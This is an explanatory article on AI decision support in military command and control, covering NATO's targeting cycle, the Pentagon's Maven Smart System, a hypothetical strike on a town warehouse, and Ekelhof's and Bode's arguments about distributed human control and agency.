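# AI decision support in military command and control: safety problems and how they differ from those of autonomous weapons

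## How commanders decide and where AI enters the process

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that support it. NATO's definition, agreed in June 2017, covers "the authority, responsibilities and activities of military commanders" in directing and coordinating forces and in carrying out orders. According to *Mapping of C2* (2020), a project of NATO's expert centre on command and control (C2COE), this is the only definition all members have agreed on. It appears in a glossary for communication and information systems rather than in doctrine, the written guidance meant to give officers a common language.

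Most headquarters work involves handling information. Staff collect reports, work out what the enemy is doing, set out options for the commander, pass on orders and check the results. Armed forces now use AI for parts of this work. An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to describe a situation, predict developments or recommend actions to a person, who then decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes these functions. Software describes a situation when it picks out vehicles in drone video and marks them on a map. It predicts when it forecasts where enemy troops will move next, and it recommends when it ranks the aircraft that could carry out a strike. These functions can overlap, since an analyst who sees twelve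 marked vehicles out of several thousand has already received a kind of recommendation about where to look.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It compares sensor readings with a target profile that people programmed beforehand. It need not use AI, and some classifications include landmines. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, cites the Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot missile battery as defences that have for decades been able to engage incoming threats fully automatically. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person watches it and can override it, because it can attack without that person's input. The same Patriot battery is not autonomous when its crew must approve each launch. With decision support, nobody comes to harm until a person acts on the software's output.

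### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the repeated process by which a military sets objectives, chooses targets and the means to attack them, carries out the attack and assesses the results. The standard public description is *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for targeting by several armed services together, whose current edition dates from November 2021. The legal scholar Ekelhof used the cycle to argue that human control is spread across the whole process, drawing on an earlier edition of the doctrine, targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. In practice, the phases overlap, and staff return to earlier ones when new information arrives.

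The first decisions are political. The North Atlantic Council, on which every member state sits, approves target sets, which are broad classes such as air defences or supply depots. It also approves the rules of engagement and the level of collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and civilian property) that commanders may accept.

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies throughout. Distinction permits attacks only on combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that avoid or minimise civilian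 harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm excessive.

Within these limits the cycle runs as follows.

1. Commander's intent, objectives and guidance. The commander of the joint task force, the officer who runs the operation, turns the political aims into military objectives. The commander decides which of the approved target sets serve them and under what restrictions, and may delegate the power to validate targets.
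2. Target development. Intelligence and operations staff analyse, check and propose possible targets. A board decides which of them are valid; the commander or a delegate chairs it, with legal advisers in support. Valid targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, for instance on the timing of an attack. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals.
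3. Capabilities analysis. Specialists work out which means would produce the desired effect, from a particular bomb to a non-lethal measure, and what collateral damage would follow. They recommend and do not decide.
4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment. The commander gives or refuses final approval. The resulting list of priority targets is a formal order to the air, land, maritime and other components to engage them.
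5. Mission planning and force execution. Component commanders and their units plan the attack in detail and carry it out. They apply the law to the facts in front of them and must cancel or suspend if those facts have changed.
6. Assessment. Intelligence staff estimate the damage, operations staff judge how the weapon performed, and together they advise the commander to strike again or to take the target off the list.

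The commander's approval in phase four therefore depends on much work by others. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting. This estimate is loose, but it explains why AI has entered mainly through the intelligence branches, which handle the most material. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution of missions, while decision support can be used in several phases of the cycle, including those in which a strike is still only an idea.

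Militaries used simple software for targeting long before machine learning. By 2018 Western forces were using the Capability Analysis Tool to calculate the effect of most conventional weapons and DCiDE to estimate collateral damage. NATO itself lags behind some of its members. It lacks some of the software for the later stages of target development and relies on national tools for weapon effects, precise coordinates and estimates of civilian harm.

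### How a possible target becomes an approved one

Target development is the phase in which possible targets are found, studied, checked, proposed and ranked. Ekelhof divides it into five functions and warns that they are hard to separate in practice.

The first step is analysis, in which staff study the enemy as a set of connected systems and look for the parts that matter most. A bridge or a radar, for example, may be important only because of what depends on it. This work can take months. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a strike on the wrong point could start a large fire, endanger people nearby and ruin an installation that the attackers would later have to pay for. Good analysis should begin in peacetime, but studying another country's weak points then is politically awkward. As a result, a coalition can run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of the start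 of fighting, after which it mostly reacts to events.

The next step is vetting, which checks that the intelligence is correct and that the target serves the function recorded in its file. NATO's current doctrine uses the term "quality control" for this step, which intelligence staff coordinate at least one command level above the task force. Vetting has to continue after the first check because a target's use can change. For example, families may move into a building that held a headquarters a few months earlier.

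Validation is a wider test of whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. It also covers the site's political or cultural sensitivity, possible interference with other operations, and what would happen if the force left the target alone. It includes another check of the sources' accuracy, so in principle there are at least two chances to catch a weak report.

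Nomination is a proposal to approve a particular person or object as a target. In NATO's process, the components submit nominations to a coordination board. Prioritisation then ranks them against the commander's guidance. Ekelhof treats the ranked list as the product of this phase, whereas under the 2021 doctrine, staff draft it in phase three and the commander approves it in phase four. NATO states that calling something a "target" does not imply that anyone may lawfully attack it, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

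### Planned strikes, fast strikes and the estimate of civilian harm

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance against targets that the force knows to exist. Some of these strikes are scheduled. Others are on call, which means that staff have prepared the attack and are waiting for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting is faster and is used for targets that the force found or selected too late for deliberate targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these targets are already on existing lists. For a wholly unexpected target, staff must still complete development, validation and ranking, but in far less time. For the most urgent class, which NATO calls time-sensitive targets, the doctrine accepts that commanders may have to take more risk. The targeting process does not cover close combat or self-defence.

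The steps immediately before and after an attack are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A unit finds a possible target, fixes its exact position, keeps track of it, chooses a weapon and obtains approval, attacks, and checks the result. NATO adds "exploit" before "assess", which means using any opportunities the attack has created. Debate about autonomous weapons has concentrated on this sequence, which belongs to phase five. Most of the target selection for a deliberate strike is finished by then, while in a dynamic strike selection and attack may be minutes apart.

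Collateral damage estimation gives the commander an approximation of the unintended casualties and destruction that an attack would cause. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. Certified analysts consider the target's location and surroundings, the weapon and the time of the attack, then change the weapon, method or timing to lower the estimate. The estimate helps the commander judge proportionality, but even when it falls below the approved level, the commander must still decide whether the expected harm would be excessive for this target and must take every feasible precaution. If the estimate exceeds the level the commander has authority to approve, a higher authority must decide.

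### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, a software platform of the US Department of Defense, is among the best-documented systems now in use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The immediate problem was that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went entirely unseen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a commercial comparison from 2022, when the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Project Maven aimed to use computer vision models, which find and label objects in images, for the first pass through the footage. Google helped at the start but withdrew in 2018 after its employees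 protested. Palantir, a data analysis company, soon became the main contractor.

The current platform puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. At US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The platform draws a yellow box around each object the vision models detect, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons within reach. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the attack and watches the effect without leaving the program.

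Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also let users ask questions in ordinary language, have the software look for patterns across thousands of detections, and request possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this in Maven. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges military vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. CSIS drew much of its description from official demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, which are good evidence of what the software can do but weaker evidence of how tired staff use it.

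Maven replaced a patchwork of older tools. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that getting from a detection to a strike used to take "about eight or nine systems", and that people moved detections between them by hand. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Many of the older sensors and terminals used their own data formats, so analysts sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are his recollection rather than a measurement, though nobody seems to dispute the general picture.

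Maven's user base has grown quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at over 100,000 that September, after the war with Iran had raised demand. Palantir has said that the number of users doubles every six months. These figures fit that claim up to January and suggest slightly slower growth since. The Pentagon has also raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, and in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, an approved acquisition with its own place in the budget.

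In August 2025 the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access to Maven, but only on the network for secret material. A licence in force since 1 October 2026 lets authorised personnel in all commands, including the reserves, open accounts on any network they are allowed to use. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, quotes an anonymous source who expects this to cover unclassified, secret and top secret versions. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that about 5,500 Marines had used the system in a single month that summer and that a Maven application had already replaced the manual filing of situation reports. The Coast Guard's force design plan of November 2026 also includes Maven among the tools meant to "drastically compress decision cycles" (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes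 Maven Smart System*).

Many of the hundred thousand users presumably never see a strike option. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data among the newer uses. As use grows, supply officers, intelligence analysts and targeting cells increasingly work from the same pool of data.

### A weapons store in a town

A hypothetical case shows where AI decision support enters a commander's decision. A NATO force is fighting an armed group, and the North Atlantic Council has approved the group's arms depots as a target set. An informant reports that the group keeps rockets in a warehouse in the middle of a town.

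Software enters the process during the search. A vision model goes through three weeks of drone video and marks every lorry that stopped at the warehouse after dark. An analyst looks at the marked clips, and nobody looks at the rest, because the tool is meant to make that unnecessary. A second program connects two of the lorries with a farm where soldiers once found launch rails, and gives the warehouse a high score as a probable weapons store. The analyst finds this persuasive and opens a target folder.

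During vetting, intelligence staff at a higher headquarters check whether the building is used as the folder claims. A language model condenses forty reports into a page for them. They can open the originals, but whether they do depends on how much time they have and how much the summary seems to leave out. At validation, the legal adviser learns that the warehouse also stores flour for the town's bakeries. It may therefore serve both civilian and military purposes, and NATO requires a careful analysis of the current facts. If doubt remains about whether a normally civilian object contributes to military action, it is presumed not to. The score cannot resolve that doubt, because someone still has to decide how much doubt a score of, say, 0.8 leaves and whether the program was measuring the right thing.

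The estimate of civilian harm comes next. For a small bomb dropped at three in the morning, the estimate is two civilian casualties, and at noon it is thirty. Suppose the commander may approve strikes with an estimate of up to ten. The commander could then approve the night attack, but the noon attack would go to a higher authority. The estimate therefore affects who makes the decision as well as informing it. If the count of people who sleep near the warehouse is out of date, the case may never reach the higher authority who should have reviewed it.

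The commander then receives the folder as one of sixty nominations, in an order suggested by software. The commander can ask questions, reject the proposal or send it back for more intelligence. Under doctrine, the commander alone decides. By this point, though, one model has identified the building, another has scored it, a third has summarised the evidence, and a calculation has estimated the harm. Staff have reviewed each step, with more time for some than for others.

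Suppose a commander has approved a 3 a.m. strike on rockets stored in a town. At dusk, a drone shows men loading crates into a lorry. The rockets may be gone if the force waits, but striking now would endanger people in the crowded street. The strike moves from deliberate to dynamic targeting. Staff run a new estimate, and software ranks the aircraft by how soon they can arrive. The legal adviser had two days for the first assessment but has perhaps fifteen minutes for this one. If the force had instead sent an autonomous weapon over the town with a target profile for lorries of that type, the last human decision would have been to launch it, and the weapon would have selected the lorry.

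Suppose the commander keeps to the original plan and the aircraft destroys the warehouse at three. A model compares images from before and after the strike and reports that the roof is gone. The images may not show whether the warehouse held rockets or who was inside. Ekelhof observes that assessing collateral damage after an air attack can require people on the ground. If nobody goes, analysts will record what the images support, and that record will enter the database where the next search begins.

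## Ekelhof's argument that human control is spread across the targeting process

The commander in the warehouse case made the formal decision, but by then software and staff had found the building, scored it and estimated the harm. Whether a person controlled that attack depends on which stages of targeting one examines. Since 2014, states have debated autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Much of the debate concerns meaningful human control, a disputed standard that requires people to have real influence over the use of force, not just a formal chance to approve or abort it. Delegates usually apply this standard to a weapon's operator at the moment of use. Ekelhof thinks this is too narrow, because people exercise control, and can lose it, from the first choice of objectives onwards.

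Merel Ekelhof was a doctoral candidate at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam when she published the argument in 2018. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs had commissioned the research. She spoke with more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, weapon specialists, commanders and their lawyers, and took part in wargames. Few civilians get that kind of access, and it came with restrictions. The Dutch defence ministry cleared the article for release, and the interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check who said what. For example, her estimate of how much targeting falls to intelligence personnel comes from one specialist at the Pentagon, and she does not vouch for it. Her material is good evidence of how the process is meant to run and how insiders describe it, but much weaker evidence of how often it goes wrong.

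### The argument of 2018, step by step

Ekelhof argues that people make most targeting decisions before anyone releases a weapon. In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) introduced the term "critical functions" into the debate to mean the selection and attack of targets, and tied it to the weapon itself. She replies that staff deal with a function like target selection in several phases, often before anyone has thought about a weapon. Civilian harm likewise comes up in the commander's guidance, in target development, in the analysis of capabilities and again when a unit plans its mission.

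Even if control is spread across the targeting process, the last decision could still matter more than the others. The person who releases the weapon may see something that nobody could have known earlier, such as a bus pulling up beside the target, and the duty to take precautions still applies at that moment. Ekelhof's claim holds as a description of where most of the deliberation happens, but it does not show that earlier deliberation can replace a check of the target just before release.

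Ekelhof next claims that staff select targets mainly during target development, by gradually narrowing the North Atlantic Council's broad target sets to particular buildings and people. "Selection" tends to mean something else in the debate about autonomous weapons, where, as Ekelhof notes, most references to targeting are really about recognition, that is, whether a weapon can tell a combatant from a civilian. In the earlier example of a weapon launched over a town with a profile for one type of lorry, the planner who approved the profile selected a target in Ekelhof's sense, while the weapon selected one in the other sense when it struck one lorry out of five. Some of the disagreement between Ekelhof and those who focus on weapons comes from this double meaning, but some is substantive, because the choice of the particular lorry matters most to the people in the street.

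Software that filters material affects what staff look at, software that labels objects affects how they understand them, and software that proposes targets affects what they discuss. Ekelhof asks what happens when the label on an image is "combatant" or "hostile intent". She also describes an American intelligence project to find mobile missile launchers and alert analysts when one changed from a harmless to a threatening posture. Somebody has to supply such a program with a model of what is normal. Most political and military leaders, she writes, think authorising machines to kill goes too far, but software that governs what people see can be "just as influential, potentially even more so".

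The warehouse example shows how this could work. The vision model marked every lorry that stopped there after dark. If the bakeries collect their flour in the morning, the analyst sees three weeks of night-time visits and no flour collections, so the folder is misleading even though every marked clip is correct. Ekelhof had no measurements of such effects in 2018, when Project Maven was about a year old, and she left open whether analysts would trust its labels too much or too little. Her argument identifies a way software can affect an approved list, but experiments and field reports are needed to determine how strong the effect is.

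Ekelhof's final premise is that people and programs form a long chain, in which a decision at one link almost always affects or limits the control that others have further along. Ekelhof adds that having many links is also an advantage because it offers many chances to catch a mistake, as when the legal adviser in the warehouse case learned about the flour.

How much those chances help depends on whether the people at each link have their own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three reviewers each miss a certain kind of mistake one time in five. If their sources and judgements are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If all three read the same machine-written summary, and it leaves out the decisive report, none of them can catch the mistake from what they have read. The number of reviewers is the same in both cases, so counting the people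 in the process is a poor way to measure control. Ekelhof does not develop this point, although the argument depends on it.

She concludes from these steps that human control must be judged across the entire process, and that unarmed software can matter as much as an autonomous weapon. Her best empirical support is a study of US drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. It found that reducing civilian casualties "depends on the entire engagement process", including planning and training, and that neglecting everything besides the aircraft had increased the risk to civilians. Ekelhof concedes that drones are not decision support, but much of the decision process around them is the same.

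### More control or less

Ekelhof does not conclude that software in the targeting process is bad. Control may grow or shrink, and she gives reasons for both.

The case for growth is strongest where nobody would otherwise look at the data. Jack Shanahan, the American general charged with finding the technology for Project Maven, told Ekelhof that a single drone video feed took at least three technicians to monitor and that staff could process only 10 to 15 percent of the data. A commander has no control over what the rest would have revealed. Software might also find connections between parts of an enemy system that people would miss, and simulate the effects of striking one of them. Time matters too, because NATO members ran short of prepared targets during the Balkan wars of the late 1990s, over Libya in 2011 and early in the campaign against Islamic State. A force with more target folders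 ready has less need for improvised strikes, which get the least checking.

Human control may also shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Ekelhof argues that when a machine takes over a task, people do not simply leave but take on different work. Drones took the pilot out of the cockpit, yet keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours could require up to 168 people, many of them in jobs that older aircraft did not need. Decision support also changes the work people do. An army that does not think through who now knows what, and who can still stop what, may end up with what she calls an unacceptable loss of control. She expects the pressure on human control to be worst in a major war, when a state may drop its own restrictions because its enemy accepts more risk.

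This conclusion is sensible but hard to test, since either outcome would fit it. Ekelhof says the result depends on whether people create a framework in which they can keep exercising control. She does not say how an army could tell, partway through, whether people are keeping control or losing it.

Ekelhof names three difficulties for armed forces that try to adopt AI. The first is their focus on hardware. They know how to buy aircraft over many years, but know much less about adopting commercial software quickly. The second is organisation. An official on the Pentagon's joint staff told her that new software generally did not work with existing systems, and that each regional command could develop its own tools. The third is the decision process, which was complicated and prone to error even before AI.

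Mind-set and organisation mostly hinder adoption of the software, and the spread of Maven across US commands indicates that the United States has made headway on both since 2018. That progress may make the decision process harder to get right. Separate systems that could not exchange data were inconvenient, but a mistake in one tended to stay there. When analysts, planners and supply officers all use one platform, a reviewer looking for a second source may find the same detection again under another heading.

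### The pilot in the rain

Ekelhof named the idea in *Autonomous weapons*, an August 2018 post for the ICRC's law and policy blog. The post describes the pilot of an F-16, an ordinary crewed fighter, on a planned night attack against a military compound, in heavy rain under an overcast sky. The aircraft carries bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, the recommended weapons, the weather forecast and an estimate of civilian harm. The estimated harm is low as long as the crew follow certain precautions. Carrying out the strike then takes very little judgement. To find the target, the pilot navigates to the area from which the bombs can reach it. The pilot does not confirm the target by eye, because the weather prevents this and headquarters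 has already approved the target. Tracking is trivial because a compound does not move. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission in flight. A computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point.

The pilot is in direct command of the weapon but relies on superiors, an onboard computer and a guidance system for nearly everything that makes the attack lawful or unlawful. Ekelhof suggests that it may be better to ask whether the military organisation can ensure meaningful control over its critical decisions than whether this pilot has it. She proposes the term "distributed control" for control that many individuals, and sometimes technologies, exercise in different phases of the targeting cycle. She keeps meaningful human control as a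 threshold for acceptable conduct but does not say where the threshold lies.

The later writings extend this argument more than they revise it. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice, and repeats the post's point that such control is neither the only nor the best approach to the human role. Her dissertation, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (Ekelhof, 2019), followed in December of that year. The conduct of war is a wider notion than control, and she lists the division of labour and legal compliance among her subjects.

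Ekelhof and Persi Paoli presented the idea for diplomats in an infographic for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, titled *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020). It shows the decisions as an iceberg, with political decisions at the bottom, military ones in order above them, and only the use of the weapon above the water. Notes on either side of each decision explain its military meaning and the applicable law. This makes the idea easier to use, since a delegate can point at a layer and ask who decides there and under which rules.

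Geiß and Lahmann (2024), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, describe Ekelhof's more recent chapter, "AI is changing the battlefield, but perhaps not how you think", as a reappraisal of what one can expect from human control, given how targeting and command really work. Other writers have applied the approach to autonomous weapons. The legal study *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* examines how commanders can use existing targeting frameworks to keep these weapons within the law.

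### Control over the process or control over each attack

Ekelhof's main opponents want human control over every individual attack. Article 36, a British campaign group, has pressed for this since 2013. It holds that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. To these opponents, distributed control looks like a way around their demand, because sharing control across the targeting process may mean that no one controlled the particular attack that killed a family.

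They would worry about a case like this. At noon, a commander approves a strike on a depot for 3 a.m. the next day. At midnight, a displaced family moves in. An analyst working on a different target list sees lights in the building but has no reason to report them, and the pilot sees only cloud. Everyone has done their job properly, and the process included a dozen human decisions, but no one who could have stopped the strike knew about the family.

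Ekelhof has a good answer to this. Demanding more awareness from the pilot would not have saved anyone, because the pilot could not see the building. The force lacked a duty to check again shortly before release and a way to get the analyst's observation to someone who could cancel the attack. One finds these gaps by examining the whole process. But giving this answer means conceding that the process is still judged by the individual attack, because the process failed by giving no one both enough knowledge of this attack and enough authority over it at the time.

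Ekelhof's F-16 example also raises a problem for advocates of meaningful human control. If the pilot lacks such control, a routine kind of bombing fails the standard, although governments usually speak of maintaining control they already have. If the pilot has it, trusting the work of others is enough, and advocates must explain why trusting software would be different. According to an article on Just Security, a law and policy website, relying on information can be enough. Its example is a fighter pilot who has meaningful control when firing at an enemy aircraft too distant to see.

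Advocates have replies to both halves of the dilemma. The F-16 pilot trusts people who had to verify the target themselves, who know what a compound and a school are, and who can be questioned. A confidence score provides none of these grounds for trust. Some routine bombing may indeed fall short, since Ekelhof's description of what armed forces do does not show that the practice is adequate. She would answer that rules written without knowledge of the practice may weaken the law that already governs it. This is a fair warning to drafters, but it does not justify the practice.

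The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by an author who helped develop the concept of meaningful human control and briefed state delegates on it in 2016, says that the early arguments never required physical control over a weapon. Those arguments included doctrines and procedures in human control and extended "beyond limited engagements". Distributed control is also compatible with a rule that, for every attack, some identifiable person must have current information and the power to stop it. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* partly combines the two positions. It proposes that the operator and the commander should understand the weapon's functions and the target's surroundings, so that they can judge whether the weapon suits a particular attack.

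The partial control that people hold in different phases of targeting gives an army control over an attack only if information can get from the person who has it to the person who can act on it before the bomb falls. Readers of Ekelhof can easily conclude that having enough careful people in enough phases is sufficient, but the family in the depot is a counterexample. Who is legally responsible when the information does not arrive in time is a separate question.

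### Fast strikes, self-defence and other armies

Ekelhof based her 2018 argument on deliberate targeting. She said that much of it also applied to dynamic targeting, but that software raised distinct issues there, which she left for later. Her post takes up some of them. A pilot on call may start with only the coordinates of an area and the hours to be there. When a target turns up, controllers pass on only what the pilot needs to engage it effectively, so the pilot may not know what kind of target it is or why the force wants it hit. Fast strikes therefore sometimes give the pilot a smaller role than deliberate targeting does.

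Ekelhof defends the theory by arguing that fast strikes also rest on earlier work. The rules of engagement, the approved target sets, the national restrictions and the commander's guidance are all in place before the lorry appears. The 2020 infographic accordingly covers both kinds of targeting. She is right about this, but those earlier decisions only set limits and do not select the lorry as a target. When a target is wholly unexpected, the claim that selection happens long before the attack no longer holds, because a handful of people do everything in a few minutes. The claim about software becomes more important, because these people have little time to check the basis for a label or a ranking. Her conclusion about unarmed software therefore still holds for dynamic targeting, but her confidence in many separate checks is no longer justified.

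Ekelhof excludes self-defence because a crew under attack does not go through an elaborate targeting process, and UNIDIR's infographic also omits it. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of targeting but harder to justify in an argument about autonomous weapons, because it removes long-standing examples such as the Phalanx gun, the Patriot battery and Israel's Iron Dome.

The political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems. Engineers began to automate these systems in the 1960s because people were too slow against low-flying missiles. The remaining operators have almost nothing to do for long stretches, then must immediately understand a complicated system, often with only a couple of seconds to authorise or veto fire. Bode examined the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988,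 2014 and 2020, and two cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which air defences hit friendly aircraft. She concludes that such problems in how people and machines interact were factors in these kinds of failures.

Distributed control can cover those seconds if it includes decisions made before the targeting cycle. Somebody decided where to place the battery, when to switch it to automatic mode, which threats to program into it and how to train the crew. In a mild example from Ekelhof's article, some combat aircraft release decoys automatically when they detect jamming, and the crew's only part is to flick a "consent" switch at the start of the mission. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point makes a similar argument about an imagined strike by an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants. It argues that it is wrong to ask only about the operator, and that one should also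 ask what control the developers had, and the planner who sent the weapon into that area.

This keeps the general idea that control is spread across many decisions, but gives up the claim that those decisions fall within the six phases of targeting. In self-defence, those phases play little part, and the decisions that matter are made in design, testing, training and deployment. This also makes the problem of shares worse, because an engineer may have made a choice years before the shot and knew nothing about the airliner on the radar screen.

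The evidence is thinnest for forces outside NATO. Ekelhof worked mainly from American projects and procedures, and left out China and Russia because reliable sources were lacking. Two years later, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote that their terms came from Western doctrine but that the underlying concepts apply to military decisions more broadly, since most major forces distinguish strategic, operational and tactical command. That is plausible, but a force that divides up the work of finding, choosing and striking targets does not necessarily divide up control, which requires that people along the way can object and be heard. An army may have three levels of command and no validation board, or a legal adviser whom nobody consults. Software that proposes targets would influence what such an army attacks at least as much as in NATO, and fewer people could correct it, so Ekelhof's warning about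 such software applies more widely than the reassurance that control is spread across the process.

### Bode's distributed agency

Bode (2025) makes a similar-sounding but stronger claim in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. She prefers the term "agency", meaning the capacity to make choices and act, because "control" suggests one person directing one device. She argues that when people work with AI, the result is distributed agency, which arises from the interaction between them and cannot be understood by examining the person and the machine separately.

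Bode criticizes the way military planners often divide up tasks, which is to list what people do well and what machines do well. A 2018 British defence paper uses this as the guiding principle for deciding what to automate. Bode argues that handing a person's task to a machine changes the work that remains and creates weaknesses that neither had before. People who only supervise, for instance, become bad at paying attention. A system that searches millions of records gives staff an ability they never had, but they then reason from output that lacks the context needed to understand human behaviour.

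She places such arrangements on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency. More data than anyone can read, the wish to fight at machine speed, and automation bias all push them towards the machine end. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequate checking, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. The same tool can fall at different points on the spectrum depending on its use. Bode would worry less about machine agency in data processing than in nomination. The warehouse case suggests that this distinction is hard to maintain, because the processing of video largely determined what the analyst nominated.

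Ekelhof's and Bode's approaches would lead an army to audit itself differently. Using Ekelhof's iceberg model, an inspector would go through the layers and note where a person decides. Bode would say that a person's presence tells the inspector little, since that person may be thinking with categories, rankings and summaries supplied by the software. Ekelhof partly recognised this, writing that such technologies change what people do and affect how they understand the battlefield. But she focuses on decisions and who makes them, whereas Bode focuses on the quality of the thinking behind them. Bode's question is more probing for decision support, because these systems leave every formal decision with the same people as before.

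Bode's question is also harder to answer than Ekelhof's, because her spectrum has no scale. She advises armed forces to map their practices along it and track how they move over time, but two honest officers could put Maven at opposite ends. An inspector can use a log to answer Ekelhof's questions about who approved a target, what information they had and what power they had to refuse.

The two disagree more sharply about the value of current practice as a guide. For Ekelhof, a standard that an ordinary bombing mission cannot meet probably rests on a misunderstanding of how armed forces work. Bode thinks that practice has lowered the standard. In her account, decades of designing and using air defences, then loitering munitions (armed drones that circle while they look for a target) and now decision support have led states to accept a reduced form of human control as appropriate, though nobody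 openly chose this. If she is right, the pilot in the rain is a poor benchmark, because the low demands on that pilot are part of what needs explaining.

Neither has shown which reading fits the history better. That would take evidence of how much real judgement aircrews and staffs exercised before automation. Bomber crews who flew at night to a map reference in earlier wars may not have exercised much. Bode's practical advice applies under either reading. States have given many reasons for keeping people involved, among them correcting the system's mistakes, providing an emergency stop, slowing decisions down and making sure someone is accountable. She wants states to say which person or group has each of these jobs over the whole life of a system. An analyst who must catch errors needs the original video and time to watch it. An officer who serves as the emergency stop needs a live picture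 of the target and a line to the aircraft.

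## Errors in what the system tells its users

An analyst checking a system for mistakes must know what kind to look for, which depends on what the software does. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. Decision support systems, for example, can fail in different ways. A vision model may misidentify a bakery van as a rocket carrier, and a forecast may place the enemy's reserves on the wrong side of a river. A language model may draft a plan that hits a hospital even when all its facts are right.

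Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, suggest that commanders ask about a tool's scope, its data and its interaction with people. Scope covers what the tool is for and whether anyone has tested it for that purpose. Data covers whether the training examples support the tool's conclusions. Interaction covers how operators understand the output, and what the person and the software can and cannot do together. Software that works out what a sniper on a given hill could see does well on scope, because it does one task and anyone can check the result by standing on the hill. In some vendors' early demonstrations, a chatbot identified enemy units, looked up facts about countries, drafted plans and sent commands to a drone. Nobody can have tested all those uses, and a conversational tone encourages users to ask for more. The framework sets no pass mark, but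 it helps commanders identify which aspects of a tool are in doubt.

### Wrong descriptions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it. A vision model learns whatever patterns separate its training examples. If those examples are aerial pictures of flooded houses in Houston, the patterns may include the spacing of American suburbs and the colour of their roofs. Probasco and colleagues show such a picture beside views of Germany and Russia, where the landscape looks quite different, and warn that a model trained on Houston might do badly there. The pictures illustrate the risk but don't measure it. Their evidence of actual failure comes from civilian models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains but began to fail in 2020 because the pandemic had changed people's habits.

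War changes habits at least as fast. Drivers avoid main roads, families sleep in schools, and soldiers hang nets over their vehicles. The model keeps drawing boxes around objects even if it no longer recognises them well. Operators can sometimes see that its performance has dropped, such as when it labels haystacks as tanks, but they have little chance of noticing the tanks it no longer marks.

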